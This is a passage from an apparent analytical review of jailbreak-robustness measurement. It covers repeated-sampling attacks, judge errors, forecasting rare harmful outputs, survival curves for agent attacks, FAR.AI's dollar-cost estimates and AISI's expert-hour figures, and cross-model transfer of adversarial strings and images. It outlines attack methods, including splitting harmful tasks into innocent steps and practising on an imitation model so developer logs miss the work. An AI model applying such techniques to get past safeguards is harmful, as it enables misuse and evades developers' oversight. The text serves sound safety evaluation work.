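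The judge's errors also accumulate with repetition, so even a low rate of false alarms can make a model look very unsafe. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will raise about ten false alarms over 10,000 attempts at a request, and nearly every request will appear to have succeeded. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests produced a success rate of 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% with a better automated grader and about 42% in an informal review by hand.

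Biroli's audit found a similar problem. Reviewers who didn't know the verdicts agreed with only 14% of the successes flagged by his main judge, and with 79% of those flagged by a stricter one. Under stricter scoring, up to 43 of his 400 requests never succeeded. Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged answer by hand, which makes their success rates of 78% and 89% more trustworthy than most figures of this kind. Their program also stopped at the first flagged answer, so a false alarm ended the search before it could find a real success, which could make the final rate too low.

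*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that repeated attempts count separately only if they are genuinely different, which requires randomness in the request, the model or its defences. Ten thousand attempts may therefore amount to far fewer. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct answers each request received, divided by the number of attempts. It also estimates how long the first success takes. If k of M recorded attempts succeeded and their order is random, the first success comes at position (M + 1)/(k + 1) on average, so four successes in 10,000 attempts imply a wait of about 2,000 attempts.

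Developers can make repetition harder. If a company suspends accounts after 20 blocked requests, an attacker who needs 10,000 attempts may need 500 accounts. The experiments above set no such limit, and Hughes and colleagues switched off an optional safety filter on Google's models because a real attacker would do the same. In an online discussion of their work, also titled *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, they said they expected separate classifiers on requests and answers to change the slope of the curve significantly. If a classifier always blocked a certain answer, an attacker could never get that answer by repeating the request.

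### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

A public model answers far more requests than any test contains, so failures too rare for a test to catch can still happen every day. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, deals with this kind of problem by estimating the largest values in a big sample from those in a smaller one. Engineers use it to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

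In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues applied it to language models. For each test request, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to that request contains the harmful content. This probability is informative even when every answer in the test was harmless, because a request that would fail once in 10,000 tries is more worrying than one that would fail once in a billion. They then examine how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests.

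They found that the negative logarithm of the largest elicitation probability shrinks as a power of the number of requests. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has one of 1 in 1,000. The negative natural logarithms are 9.2 and 6.9, so increasing the number of requests tenfold multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.75. If the pattern continues, it falls to 5.2 for 10,000 requests and 3.9 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 180 and 1 in 50. In practice, they fit the power law to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

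To check the method, the researchers had a version of Claude without refusal training write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the requests and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast of the largest probability was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low in 72% of cases. When the researchers forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

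The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A line fitted to ten data points is unreliable when extended a hundred times beyond them, because an unlucky test sample can change its slope a lot.

Measuring a tiny probability by repeated sampling takes many queries, so in most of their experiments Jones and colleagues instead calculated how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence. This misses every response that gives the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment that used repeated sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted, 75% of the time, when the most dangerous request would succeed on more than half of attempts.

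Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the total probability of a harmful answer with less computation. They create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity away from refusal, then collect answers from that version. They weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would produce that exact answer, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. This cancels out the bias introduced by sampling from the unsafe version. Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The estimated risk for the original is then ½ × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

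This method matched the results of plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. It could estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, while 500 harmless answers from the original model would only have ruled out a risk above about 0.6%. It needs access to the model's internal parameters, so the developer can use it but most outside testers cannot. It also depends on the unsafe version producing the same kinds of harmful answer as the original would.

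The estimates that needed less computation showed how much small changes in wording matter. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 innocent paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated Phi-4's risk at 5 in a trillion. For a paraphrase that asked about ways to "belittle" someone, they estimated it at 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. No one could confirm the lower figure by plain sampling, but the estimates for many other requests also shifted by several orders of magnitude. A very low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low when another user words the request differently.

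The researchers used 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases as a test set to predict how likely the worst unseen paraphrase was to exceed a given level of risk. The predictions closely matched the measured values.

Both forecasting methods require the requests in use to come from the same source as the requests in the test. This was true in both studies because the researchers split one pool of machine-written requests in two. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their requests in response to the model, and that they did not study such shifts. When an attacker does this, the tail of the old distribution no longer describes the risk. Results from Hughes and colleagues suggest how large the error could be. Their random variants needed about 6,000 attempts per request to break 74% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 274 when many examples of compliant answers were placed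 before each request. Even a perfect forecast for the first attack would have overstated the number of attempts needed for the second about twentyfold.

### Time to the first jailbreak

Attackers who adapt are hard to describe with a fixed chance of success per attempt, but testers can still record how long each target resisted. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) do this in *Helpful to a Fault* with survival analysis, which medical statisticians use to study how long patients live after treatment. If a patient is still alive when a study ends, statisticians call the case censored, because they know only that the patient survived at least as long as the study lasted. If every attempt at a request fails during a test, that request is censored in the same sense.

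The standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which multiplies the shares that survive each step. Suppose testers attack 100 requests and break 20 with their first strategy. They then abandon 30 of the other 80 for lack of time, and their second strategy breaks 10 of the remaining 50. The estimated share surviving both strategies is 80% × 80%, or 64%. Counting the 30 abandoned requests as survivors would have given 70%. The calculation assumes that the abandoned requests were as hard to break as the others, which would be wrong if testers gave up on the ones that seemed hopeless.

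Talokar and colleagues tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as email and web browsers. One model invented a harmless-looking persona and split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. A second model conducted the conversation and adapted when the agent refused. The researchers tried up to ten such strategies on each of 176 prompts, with up to ten turns per strategy. Attacks succeeded on about 85% of prompts against Qwen3-Next, 44% against GPT-5.1 and 29% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tried all ten strategies on every prompt where no attack succeeded, so the Kaplan–Meier curve here is the same as a simple count. The curve would be more useful for a bounty, where people give up at different times.

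Each curve is summarised in one number, the sum of the shares of prompts broken by the end of each stage. If half the prompts break on the first strategy for one model and no others do, its total over ten strategies is 5. If the same half break only on the tenth strategy for another model, its total is 0.5. Both models have a final success rate of 50%, but an attacker needs only one strategy to reach that rate on the first model and all ten on the second.

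Survival analysis can also separate the effects of different conditions. The hazard is the chance that the next strategy succeeds against a prompt after all earlier ones have failed. Talokar and colleagues compared hazards between languages, adjusting for task difficulty. Attacks in Urdu had between 1.18 and 2.08 times the hazard of attacks in English on Gemini 3 Flash (a 95% confidence interval), while attacks in Telugu had between 0.44 and 0.74 times the English hazard on Qwen3-Next. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. Earlier research found that chatbots were consistently more vulnerable in less widely used languages, but these results do not support that finding for agents.

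These survival times all come from one method of attack. Talokar and colleagues also gave the same tasks to X-Teaming, an older automated attacker built for chatbots, and scored how much of each harmful task the agent completed. When each attacker had five strategies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 28% against the new attacker and 2% against X-Teaming. It scored 16% when they simply asked it once.

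## Whether jailbreak techniques run out and what finding one costs

Talokar and colleagues' attacker succeeded where an older one mostly failed, so a test result depends on which attack techniques exist at the time. If people keep inventing new techniques, a clean result will go out of date. If the number of techniques is limited, developers could eventually collect them all and defend against them.

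### Old techniques in new combinations

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) argues that most new jailbreaks are recombinations of old ones. The study used language models to break down the attacks in 32 jailbreaking papers, published over two years, into the skills they relied on, then merged similar skills into a dictionary. Attacks that had not been used to build it could be described as combinations of a few earlier skills, and the descriptions improved as the dictionary grew. A model trained on many combinations of these skills also resisted unfamiliar attacks better.

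How much this shows depends on how broadly the dictionary defines a skill. An entry such as "hide the purpose of the request" would fit almost any jailbreak, including ones nobody has thought of. If a bigger dictionary describes new attacks better, the smaller one was missing some skills.

Even a fixed set of techniques can produce a very large number of jailbreaks. To test four leading models in July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for attacks (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). 23 blocks carry the harmful request, 21 are optional additions, 17 transform the content, and six are follow-up messages. Each attack uses one block that carries the request, any number of the additions, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up. That gives 23 × 2<sup>21</sup> × 18 × 7, or about six billion combinations. The blocks are incompatible in many of these combinations,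 but compatible in more than 100 million.

A classifier that detects dangerous answers can block them however the attacker disguised the request, so a developer does not have to block each combination of jailbreak techniques separately. The number of combinations matters more for defences trained to detect particular attacks.

Whether discovery appears to slow down depends on whether testers count individual techniques or combinations of technique and risk. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes an automated system for attacking AI agents that works from a list of 12 strategies and nine categories of risk. Its first 500 successful attacks covered every strategy and every category. They also covered more than 95 of the 108 possible pairings of strategy and category in one type of attack and more than 65 in another, and both numbers were still growing. The count of strategies had stopped growing because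 it had reached 12, the limit the designers set when they fixed the list in advance.

*AutoPI* (2026) also measures coverage against a fixed catalogue, which lists ways to plant instructions in material that an agent reads. It notes that the red-teaming system for Google's Gemini 4 rewards new techniques, but that Google hasn't published a list of strategies or coverage figures. So outsiders can't tell whether that system is still finding new techniques or has run out.

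### What further searching finds

An automated attacker can stop finding new techniques because it keeps repeating one that works. *CoFiBreak* (2026) studies attackers trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attacks. These attackers can reach a high success rate with near-copies of a single attack. When the researchers also rewarded variety, their attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies on leading models as the best alternative. It was scored against a list of strategies that it could not add to, so the researchers' choice of list limited even this higher count.

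*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of finding flaws in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The tests covered six kinds of flaw, including data leaks and misuse of tools. With the same number of queries, random prompts found 5 flaws, three human experts 12, standard templates 18, and an existing automated attacker 23. The paper's own system, which keeps varying its attacks and checks that it covers every category, found 47, so the existing attacker missed at least half of the flaws.

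Their system also showed diminishing returns. It found 47 flaws with a limit of 1,000 prompts, 49 with a limit of 2,000, and 52 with no limit. Judging from the efficiency figures, the unlimited search used about 4,700 prompts, so each doubling added roughly two flaws. This resembles the steady gain per doubling that Böhme and Falk found in fuzzing, although three data points are too few to establish a law. Switching from the existing attacker to the new system added 24 flaws, compared with five from more than quadrupling the new system's search.

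Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that a new search method can find jailbreaks where earlier testing found none, in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*. They chose harmful requests on which an attacking model had failed in thousands of attempts. They then trained an attacker against a version of the target that rarely refused, and as the attacker improved, they switched to slightly stricter versions, ending with the original target. This let the attacker learn from partial progress, which it could not do when the target refused everything.

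The method found jailbreaks in all 12 combinations of request and target, with average success rates from below 1% to 61% per attempt. Training directly against the original target and an earlier method designed for the same problem each produced a clear success in only one combination. After 3,000 failures, the rule of three would have correctly put the untrained attacker's success rate below 0.1%, but that bound did not apply to the trained attacker.

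The new method had a lower success rate than the earlier one on both targets when one attacker trained on several requests at once. Its training also requires access to the target's internal parameters, so outsiders can use it only on open models, while a developer could use it on any of its own.

Attacks still work on the newest models. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These are rates for individual attempts, so they do not show that either model has a universal jailbreak.

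### Attackers and targets of different ability

Jailbreaks might become rare even if techniques never run out, because more capable models may be better at recognizing them. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having language models attack each other. The researchers removed the safety training from 22 models so that they would not refuse to act as attackers, and collected results for more than 600 pairings with 29 targets. The attackers used four methods that imitate human testers, on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. The researchers kept only the most successful method's result for each pairing.

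They measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They then converted each score p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 98% to 99% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 67%. The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's. Across the targets that fitted the pattern, the median relationship was

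logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79

The success rate therefore follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero when the attacker is far behind the target, rises steeply as the attacker catches up, and levels off near 100%. When attacker and target have the same score, the formula gives a success rate of 31%.

Panfilov and colleagues assumed in their forecast that a human attacker would score 89.8%. The formula gives the success rates below. The last column shows a target that stays at 80% while attackers improve.

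| Exam score | Human attacker against a target with this score | Attacker with this score against a target at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 89% | 9% |
| 80% | 64% | 31% |
| 90% | 30% | 65% |
| 95% | 11% | 87% |
| 98% | 2% | 97% |

If attackers stay the same, as humans roughly do, their success rate falls as models improve. If a model stays in use while attackers get access to better models, its safeguards become easier to break even if no one changes them. If both sides improve equally, the predicted success rate stays the same. On this account, human testers' failure to break a very capable model shows little about what an attacker using an equally capable model could do.

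The forecast assumes that general ability is a good measure of defence, which is doubtful. Panfilov and colleagues left four early Llama models out of their fit for target ability because these resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably as a result of heavy safety training. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that differences in ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness in a public competition to attack AI agents. AISI attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort that companies put into them. It adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack, for example if it can decode messages that the weaker model monitoring it cannot.

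The two studies used different attackers. The models in the first had 25 attempts per request and a fixed set of methods, while people in a competition can look for whatever weakness a particular system has. A model can also get better at attacking without becoming more capable in general. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve may not hold if someone trains a weak model specifically to attack. Burzyński and colleagues did something close to this, using an attacker with about nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) against targets with about 31 billion and 120 billion.

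### FAR.AI's test of four leading models

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI wanted to know how well companies had defended their models against techniques that anyone could find. They took most of their 67 building blocks from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted the ideas rather than copy published prompts, because developers tend to block exact wordings that circulate widely.

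They could run only a tiny fraction of the 100 million combinations. A program picked 1,000 variants at random, and one experienced tester designed another 500 by choosing blocks that tend to work well together. The targets were xAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 360 harmful requests were divided equally among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for specific technical information with no innocent use, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half were less technical but plainly harmful. When each request was tried ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

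To save money, the researchers screened the variants in three stages, separately for each model and domain.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Share that had to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 others | 50% |
| 3 | all 72 | 75% |

A variant that passed the third stage in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak. An answer counted as a success only if three automated judges agreed that it complied with the request, was relevant to it, and contained at least half of a list of harmful details.

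| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random variants | From 500 expert-guided variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expert guidance raised the share of variants that worked from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini. The expert had not tailored the variants to any model, so a determined attacker might do better. Random and expert-guided attacks succeeded and failed in much the same places, and Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on known weak points more effective but did not uncover new kinds of weakness. But both sets of attacks were built from the same 67 blocks, so the expert had little chance to find anything very different.

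The other two models could still have many jailbreaks, even though testing found none. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 random variants works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all combinations do. With 100 million combinations, that allows for up to 300,000 jailbreaks.

### Taking the cost estimate apart

Timm and colleagues measure robustness in dollars in two ways, which give quite different figures. The simpler one divides the total spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This comes to $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also gives $24 for cyberattacks on Grok alone.

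The other measure estimates what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable. The attacker takes candidates in random order and tests each on eight requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker goes on to 103 requests, and stops at the first candidate that passes. The expected cost is

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

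Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents, and one candidate in ten passes the eight-request screen. The attacker makes eight attempts on every candidate and another 95 on each one that passes, an average of 17.5 attempts, or $1.75, per candidate. If 20 of 1,000 candidates are universal jailbreaks that would pass both tests, the attacker tries an average of 50 candidates to find one and spends $87.50. If the successful candidates resemble each other enough to require multiplying the estimate by 1.5, it rises to about $131.

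By this measure, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the domains where the test found one. The models rank in the same order on both measures, but the cheapest domain to break on Grok differs.

#### Price per attempt

The price of a jailbreak attempt depends on what the developer charges and how much text the model processes. If a developer doubled its prices, its model would appear twice as expensive to break, even though its safeguards had not improved. An attacker using a stolen account would pay nothing.

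#### Candidates tried

The number of candidates tried is the size of the pool divided by the number of successes expected in it, assuming the attacker learns nothing from one candidate to the next. On the two weaker models, the human expert's choices worked 12 and 26 times as often as random ones, so an attacker with similar skill would need far fewer tries.

#### Near-duplicates

The correction for near-duplicates counts ten versions of one idea as less of a weakness than ten unrelated ideas. It compares the building blocks in each pair of candidates, ignoring any that all candidates share. If one candidate uses blocks A, B and C and another uses B, C and D, they share two of the four blocks, so their similarity is 0.5. Two equally good candidates with that similarity count as 1.33 separate successes, and the estimated cost rises by a factor of 2/1.33, or 1.5.

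This correction is hard to justify in an estimate of an attacker's effort. Someone who draws candidates at random from a pool of 1,000 with ten successes will need about 91 draws on average to find the first one, whether the ten are near-copies or have nothing in common. Similarity matters more to the developer, who might be able to block ten near-copies with one fix.

#### The 103-request confirmation

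The figure of 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. It is the smallest number of requests that lets the attacker distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The calculation allows a 5% chance of accepting the weaker one and a 20% chance of rejecting the stronger. To distinguish 80% from 75%, the attacker would need 441 requests, and the estimated cost would rise roughly in proportion.

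The confirmation step is part of the hypothetical attacker's procedure, while the test itself used 72 requests per domain. Few real attackers would need this step, because somebody who wants ten answers can stop after getting them, without proving that the method would work on 75% of all possible requests. Screening already saves a lot of money, since running all 103 requests on every candidate would cost an attacker $719 to $954 on Grok.

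### The floor of $14,200

When a test finds no universal jailbreak, the formula divides by zero and the cost becomes infinite. Timm and colleagues avoid this with the rule of three. They calculate the cost as though the pool contained three successes, the most that is consistent with finding none at 95% confidence, and report the result as ">$14.2k".

The same figure appears for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five domains, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where the test found no universal jailbreak on either. It is also the same whether or not the attacker screens candidates, although an attacker who doesn't should pay more. If the formula were run separately for each model, models with different prices would have different figures. The figure is a single ceiling on what the test can measure at its chosen settings, and it depends on an individual model's data only in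 that the test found no universal jailbreak.

The floor therefore cannot be used to rank the models that reach it, since one might break on the 1,001st variant while another might withstand all 100 million. If FAR.AI had run 2,000 random variants and found nothing, the same reasoning would have raised the floor to about $28,400 without any change to the models. The 500 expert-guided variants alone would support only half the actual floor.

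FAR.AI's statement that costs vary "over a hundredfold" compares the floor with Grok's $58, which comes from the other measure. If the formula is used for both, the floor is about 87 times Grok's median of $164. The real difference could be much larger, because the floor is only a lower bound.

Timm and colleagues write that if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. The calculation supports a weaker claim. It puts a lower bound on average spending, and an individual attacker may be lucky. Suppose 0.3% of candidates work, the highest share that the clean run allows. An attacker then needs 334 candidates on average, which is where the $14,200 comes from. But the number needed varies widely from one attacker to another:

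- About 63% of attackers would spend less than $14,200.
- Half would spend less than about $9,800.
- One in 20 would succeed within 17 candidates, for about $720.

If 100 people searched separately, several would probably find a jailbreak for under $1,000.

#### Jailbreaks that the judges missed

The floor also depends on whether the test would have recognized a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand to check the automated judges, and found that they had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures.

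Because the judges missed 23.6% of successes, the 75% threshold is stricter than it looks. If the misses fall at random, a jailbreak has to work on about 98% of requests to have a recorded rate of 75%. One that works on 85% of requests would have a recorded rate of about 65% and pass the final stage only about one time in 20. In biology, where the judges missed a third of successes, even a jailbreak that works on every request would usually fail that stage.

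The judges probably miss certain kinds of answer rather than missing at random, so some jailbreaks are barely affected while others go entirely undetected. If the misses were random, it is unlikely that 231 of the 500 expert-guided variants would have passed on Gemini.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but argue that the error rates are similar enough across models for the comparison to hold. This is reasonable for Grok and Gemini, but nobody has measured the miss rate for the strongest models. The hand-labelled sample included 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are earlier models from the two developers of the strongest models. Staff first marked five of the GPT-5.5 answers as successes, all of which the judges had missed, but reversed all five in a second, blind review, which left no real successes on which to test the judges.

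#### Attacks that adapt to the target

FAR.AI ran only static attacks, which an attacker writes in advance and sends unchanged. It left out attacks that query a model repeatedly and use its responses to improve, because they cost too much to run across so many variants and requests. Timm and colleagues say these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where static ones tend to stop working.

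The floor therefore excludes the attacks a serious adversary would most likely use on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An adaptive attack might cost more than $14,200 or much less, and a test of static attacks cannot determine which. FAR.AI describes the result as "not a certificate of safety" and says its dollar figures assume an attacker with its own tools.

### Expert hours as a measure

AISI measures the effort needed to break a model by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. This measure accounts for attackers who adapt and invent new attacks, which FAR.AI's random search does not. As of December 2025, AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tried, so they could report the time it took to find one rather than a lower bound.

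AISI compared two systems released six months apart, both attacked with requests for help with biological misuse. The earlier one took ten minutes of an expert's time and the later one more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. In Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a member of the AISI team gives other comparisons from its work:

| What differed | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
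| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Developer | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Subject of the requests, on the same model | 10 minutes (other harmful subjects) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and chance is one reason it is rough. If a break is equally likely in every minute of searching, a single success after seven hours is compatible with an average time of anywhere from two hours to more than 250. On the same assumption, if two systems were equally hard to break, the second would take at least 42 times as long as the first in only about one in 43 comparisons. Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, so the difference between those two times is probably real, although AISI may have chosen a striking example. A tenfold difference, like the one between developers, would arise by chance in about one in 11 comparisons.

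The times also leave out earlier work. The ten-minute success used a publicly known vulnerability, so the figure covers looking it up and applying it, but not discovering it. The testers had to invent a new attack for the later system. The most extreme case of reuse is in FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), which reports that a public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

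Experts also get better with practice. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. If the testers who needed seven hours were more skilled than they had been six months earlier, the safeguards had improved by more than the testing times indicate. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert but does not say how much longer, which matters for any threat model that involves amateurs.

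The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported in May 2026 that AISI had taken six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 some weeks later and found no universal jailbreak in any domain, with either random or expert-guided variants.

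OpenAI had updated its safeguards several times after AISI's attack, so the two teams may have faced different defences. Even so, six hours of expert time at an assumed rate of $200 an hour costs $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound. That sum doesn't include the years of practice needed to gain the expertise.

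## How far a test result carries to another model, version or deployment

If OpenAI's updates explain why AISI broke GPT-5.5 and FAR.AI later did not, both results were right about the system each team attacked, even though both systems were called GPT-5.5. Many users also have a system that differs from the one in the published test, because they have a newer version, have connected the model to their email, or have chosen a competitor's model that fewer people have attacked.

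The result of a successful attack is easier to carry over to another model than the result of a failed one. Anyone who has a successful attack can run it on the second model, and the attack transfers if it works there too. A team that fails to break the first model has no working attack to run on the second, so its failure is evidence about the second model only if there is some reason to think the two share their weaknesses.

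### Text attacks that transferred

Researchers had known for years that an image altered to fool one classifier often fools others. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, showed that jailbreaks can transfer too. Their program searched for near-gibberish strings that made a model more likely to begin its answer to a harmful request by agreeing. The search needs the model's internal parameters, so they ran it on two families of small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, using 25 harmful requests. They added the resulting strings to 388 requests, which they sent to commercial models whose parameters they could not see.

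| Model | Requests answered without an attack | Requests answered with at least one of four strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

Zou and colleagues suggest that the strings worked well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on answers from ChatGPT. The figure for PaLM 2 is not quite comparable with the others, because an attack counted as successful if any of eight answers complied with the request. Strings that got Claude 1 to comply with nearly half the requests almost never worked on Claude 2, although both models came from the same developer.

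The strings' success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, because the later strings relied on quirks of the models used in the search.

The choice of source model also matters. In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024), strings of the same kind developed on a small Llama 2 model succeeded on 30% of requests to GPT-3.5, 8% of those to Vicuna, and none of those to GPT-4 or a larger Llama 2 model. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4 in the meantime, but a tester who had used only Llama 2 as a stand-in would have concluded that GPT-4 was safe from these attacks.

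### Why some attacks transfer and others do not

Models trained on similar data tend to respond similarly to the same input, even if they represent it differently internally. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) that an attack can transfer between models if it changes the input, but usually not if it directly changes a model's internal representation.

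They prove this for a simplified network that computes

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of H numbers that represents the input x inside the network, and w is the list of weights that turns it into an output. If a second network's representation is a rotated copy of the first one's, and its weights are rotated to match, the two networks give the same output for every input. Any change an attacker makes to x therefore has the same effect on both outputs.

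Suppose instead that the attacker adds a disturbance δ to the representation itself. The first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation between them. If the rotation is random, the second output changes in the wrong direction half the time. The disturbance that most damages the first network has an effect on the second whose average size is about √(2/(πH)) times as large, where H is the number of values in the representation. For H = 4,096, which is common for a small language model, that is 1.2%. The calculation shows how transfer can fail, but it does not predict how often it will, because real models are not random rotations of each other.

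Experiments on language models showed the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues fed models 80 artificial vectors matching no words. The vectors broke the model they were tuned on but rarely any other. The researchers also developed ordinary text strings on pairs of models that accept both text and images. Some of these strings succeeded on every request to a third model and on none to a fourth, and they tended to work best on models built around the same language model as the source models.

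*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on more than 40 open models that take images. Pictures tuned to make a model answer harmful requests always worked on the models they were tuned on, even when tuned on eight at once, but hardly ever on any other. Sharing a language model or image-processing component made no difference. One possible reason is that in most of these systems an adapter turns the picture into vectors and passes them to the language model, so the picture acts more like a disturbance of the model's internal representation than like text.

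Attack pictures did transfer between nearly identical models. A judging model scored answers for how harmful and useful they were, and a model typically scored about 87.5% when shown a picture tuned on it. The same picture raised the scores of models with the same starting point but extra training data from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained an attacked model for two more passes through the same data, its score with the picture fell to about 40%, compared with roughly 30% without it. Pictures tuned on eight close relatives of a target model worked nearly as well on the target itself.

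Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility that transferable image jailbreaks exist. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, have since reported images that transfer from a single source model to models from other families. Their method favours robust shapes over fine pixel detail. The earlier failure to find transfer was therefore partly due to the limits of the attack method.

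### Measuring how alike two models are

If similar representations help attacks to transfer, a tester might use similarity to predict which models will fail under the same attacks. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tests this prediction on 20 open models with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Each model received 10,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers listed each prompt's 100 neighbours, the other prompts that the model represented most similarly to it. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbours on both models' lists divided by the number on either. If two models share 60 of the 100 neighbours, their lists contain 140 different prompts in total, so the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43.

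The researchers then applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each resulting prompt from every model. For each pair of models, they checked how well a jailbreak's average score on one predicted whether it would ever succeed on the other. The prediction was never poor for very similar models, and it improved fairly steadily with similarity among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But some dissimilar pairs also shared many jailbreaks, so low similarity does not prove that two models have different weaknesses.

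An attacker can also make a model more similar to the target. Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the models shared about 59 of every 100 neighbours instead of 44. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator transferred better to the original after this training.

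An attacker could therefore ask the real model only harmless questions, then practise on a private copy. During this practice the developer would have no harmful requests to detect, and its logs would omit most of the attacker's work. The experiments did not include separate safety classifiers. Angell and colleagues recommend these classifiers because an imitation of the model would not reproduce them.

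### Two competitions to attack AI agents

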